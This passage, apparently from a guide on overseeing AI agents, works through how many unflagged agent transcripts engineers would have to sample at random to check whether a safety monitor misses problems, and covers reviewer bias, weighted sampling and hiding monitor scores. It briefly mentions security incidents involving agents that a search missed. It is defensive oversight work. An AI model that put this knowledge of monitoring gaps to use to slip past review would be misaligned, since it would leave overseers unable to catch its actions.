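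Random reading takes a lot of time when problems are rare. If a share p of unflagged transcripts have a problem, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, the team needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of unflagged transcripts with a problem | Sample for a 50% chance of including one | Sample for a 95% chance | Reading time for the larger sample |
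|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 499 hours |

To detect a 1% problem rate, the engineers would have to read about 300 transcripts. At two a day, this would take 150 working days, or about seven months. This assumes that they recognise every problem they read. If they recognise only 60%, they would have to read 498 transcripts.

A 1% rate would be a serious failure. The original monitor leaves about 268 transcripts unflagged each day, so 1% of them would be 2.7 missed problems, as many as the monitor catches. If the monitor works as well as the team believes, the true rate is only about 0.1%, and two random readings a day would find a problem less than once a year. The sample is therefore a poor way to find individual problems, but 299 readings without one would be fairly good evidence that the monitor isn't missing half of the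 problems.

With 12 transcripts a day and the stricter monitor, those two readings would usually force the team to leave one or two flags unread, and about one in five of that monitor's flags is real. The engineers should skip the lowest-ranked flags, which are less likely than average to be real. They could also do the random readings on quiet days, provided they still choose from every day's transcripts.

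The team can make better use of the same number of readings by sampling some groups more heavily. It might read transcripts from agents with access to live systems at four times the rate of the others, because a missed problem there would do more damage. To estimate the overall rate of problems, it would then have to count each problem found in that group as a quarter of one found elsewhere.

Readers who know that a transcript is unflagged will expect to find nothing, and people miss more when they expect targets to be rare. The system could mix the random transcripts into the ordinary queue and hide the monitor's score until the engineer has recorded a verdict. It would also have to hide the scores for real flags and any note of what triggered them, so engineers would lose information that helps them read quickly. A team might therefore do this for only part of the queue.

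The sample should come from a complete list of the agents' runs rather than the monitor's own records. Anthropic's first search for security incidents left out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident, so reviewers could not have found it by randomly sampling the scanned transcripts.
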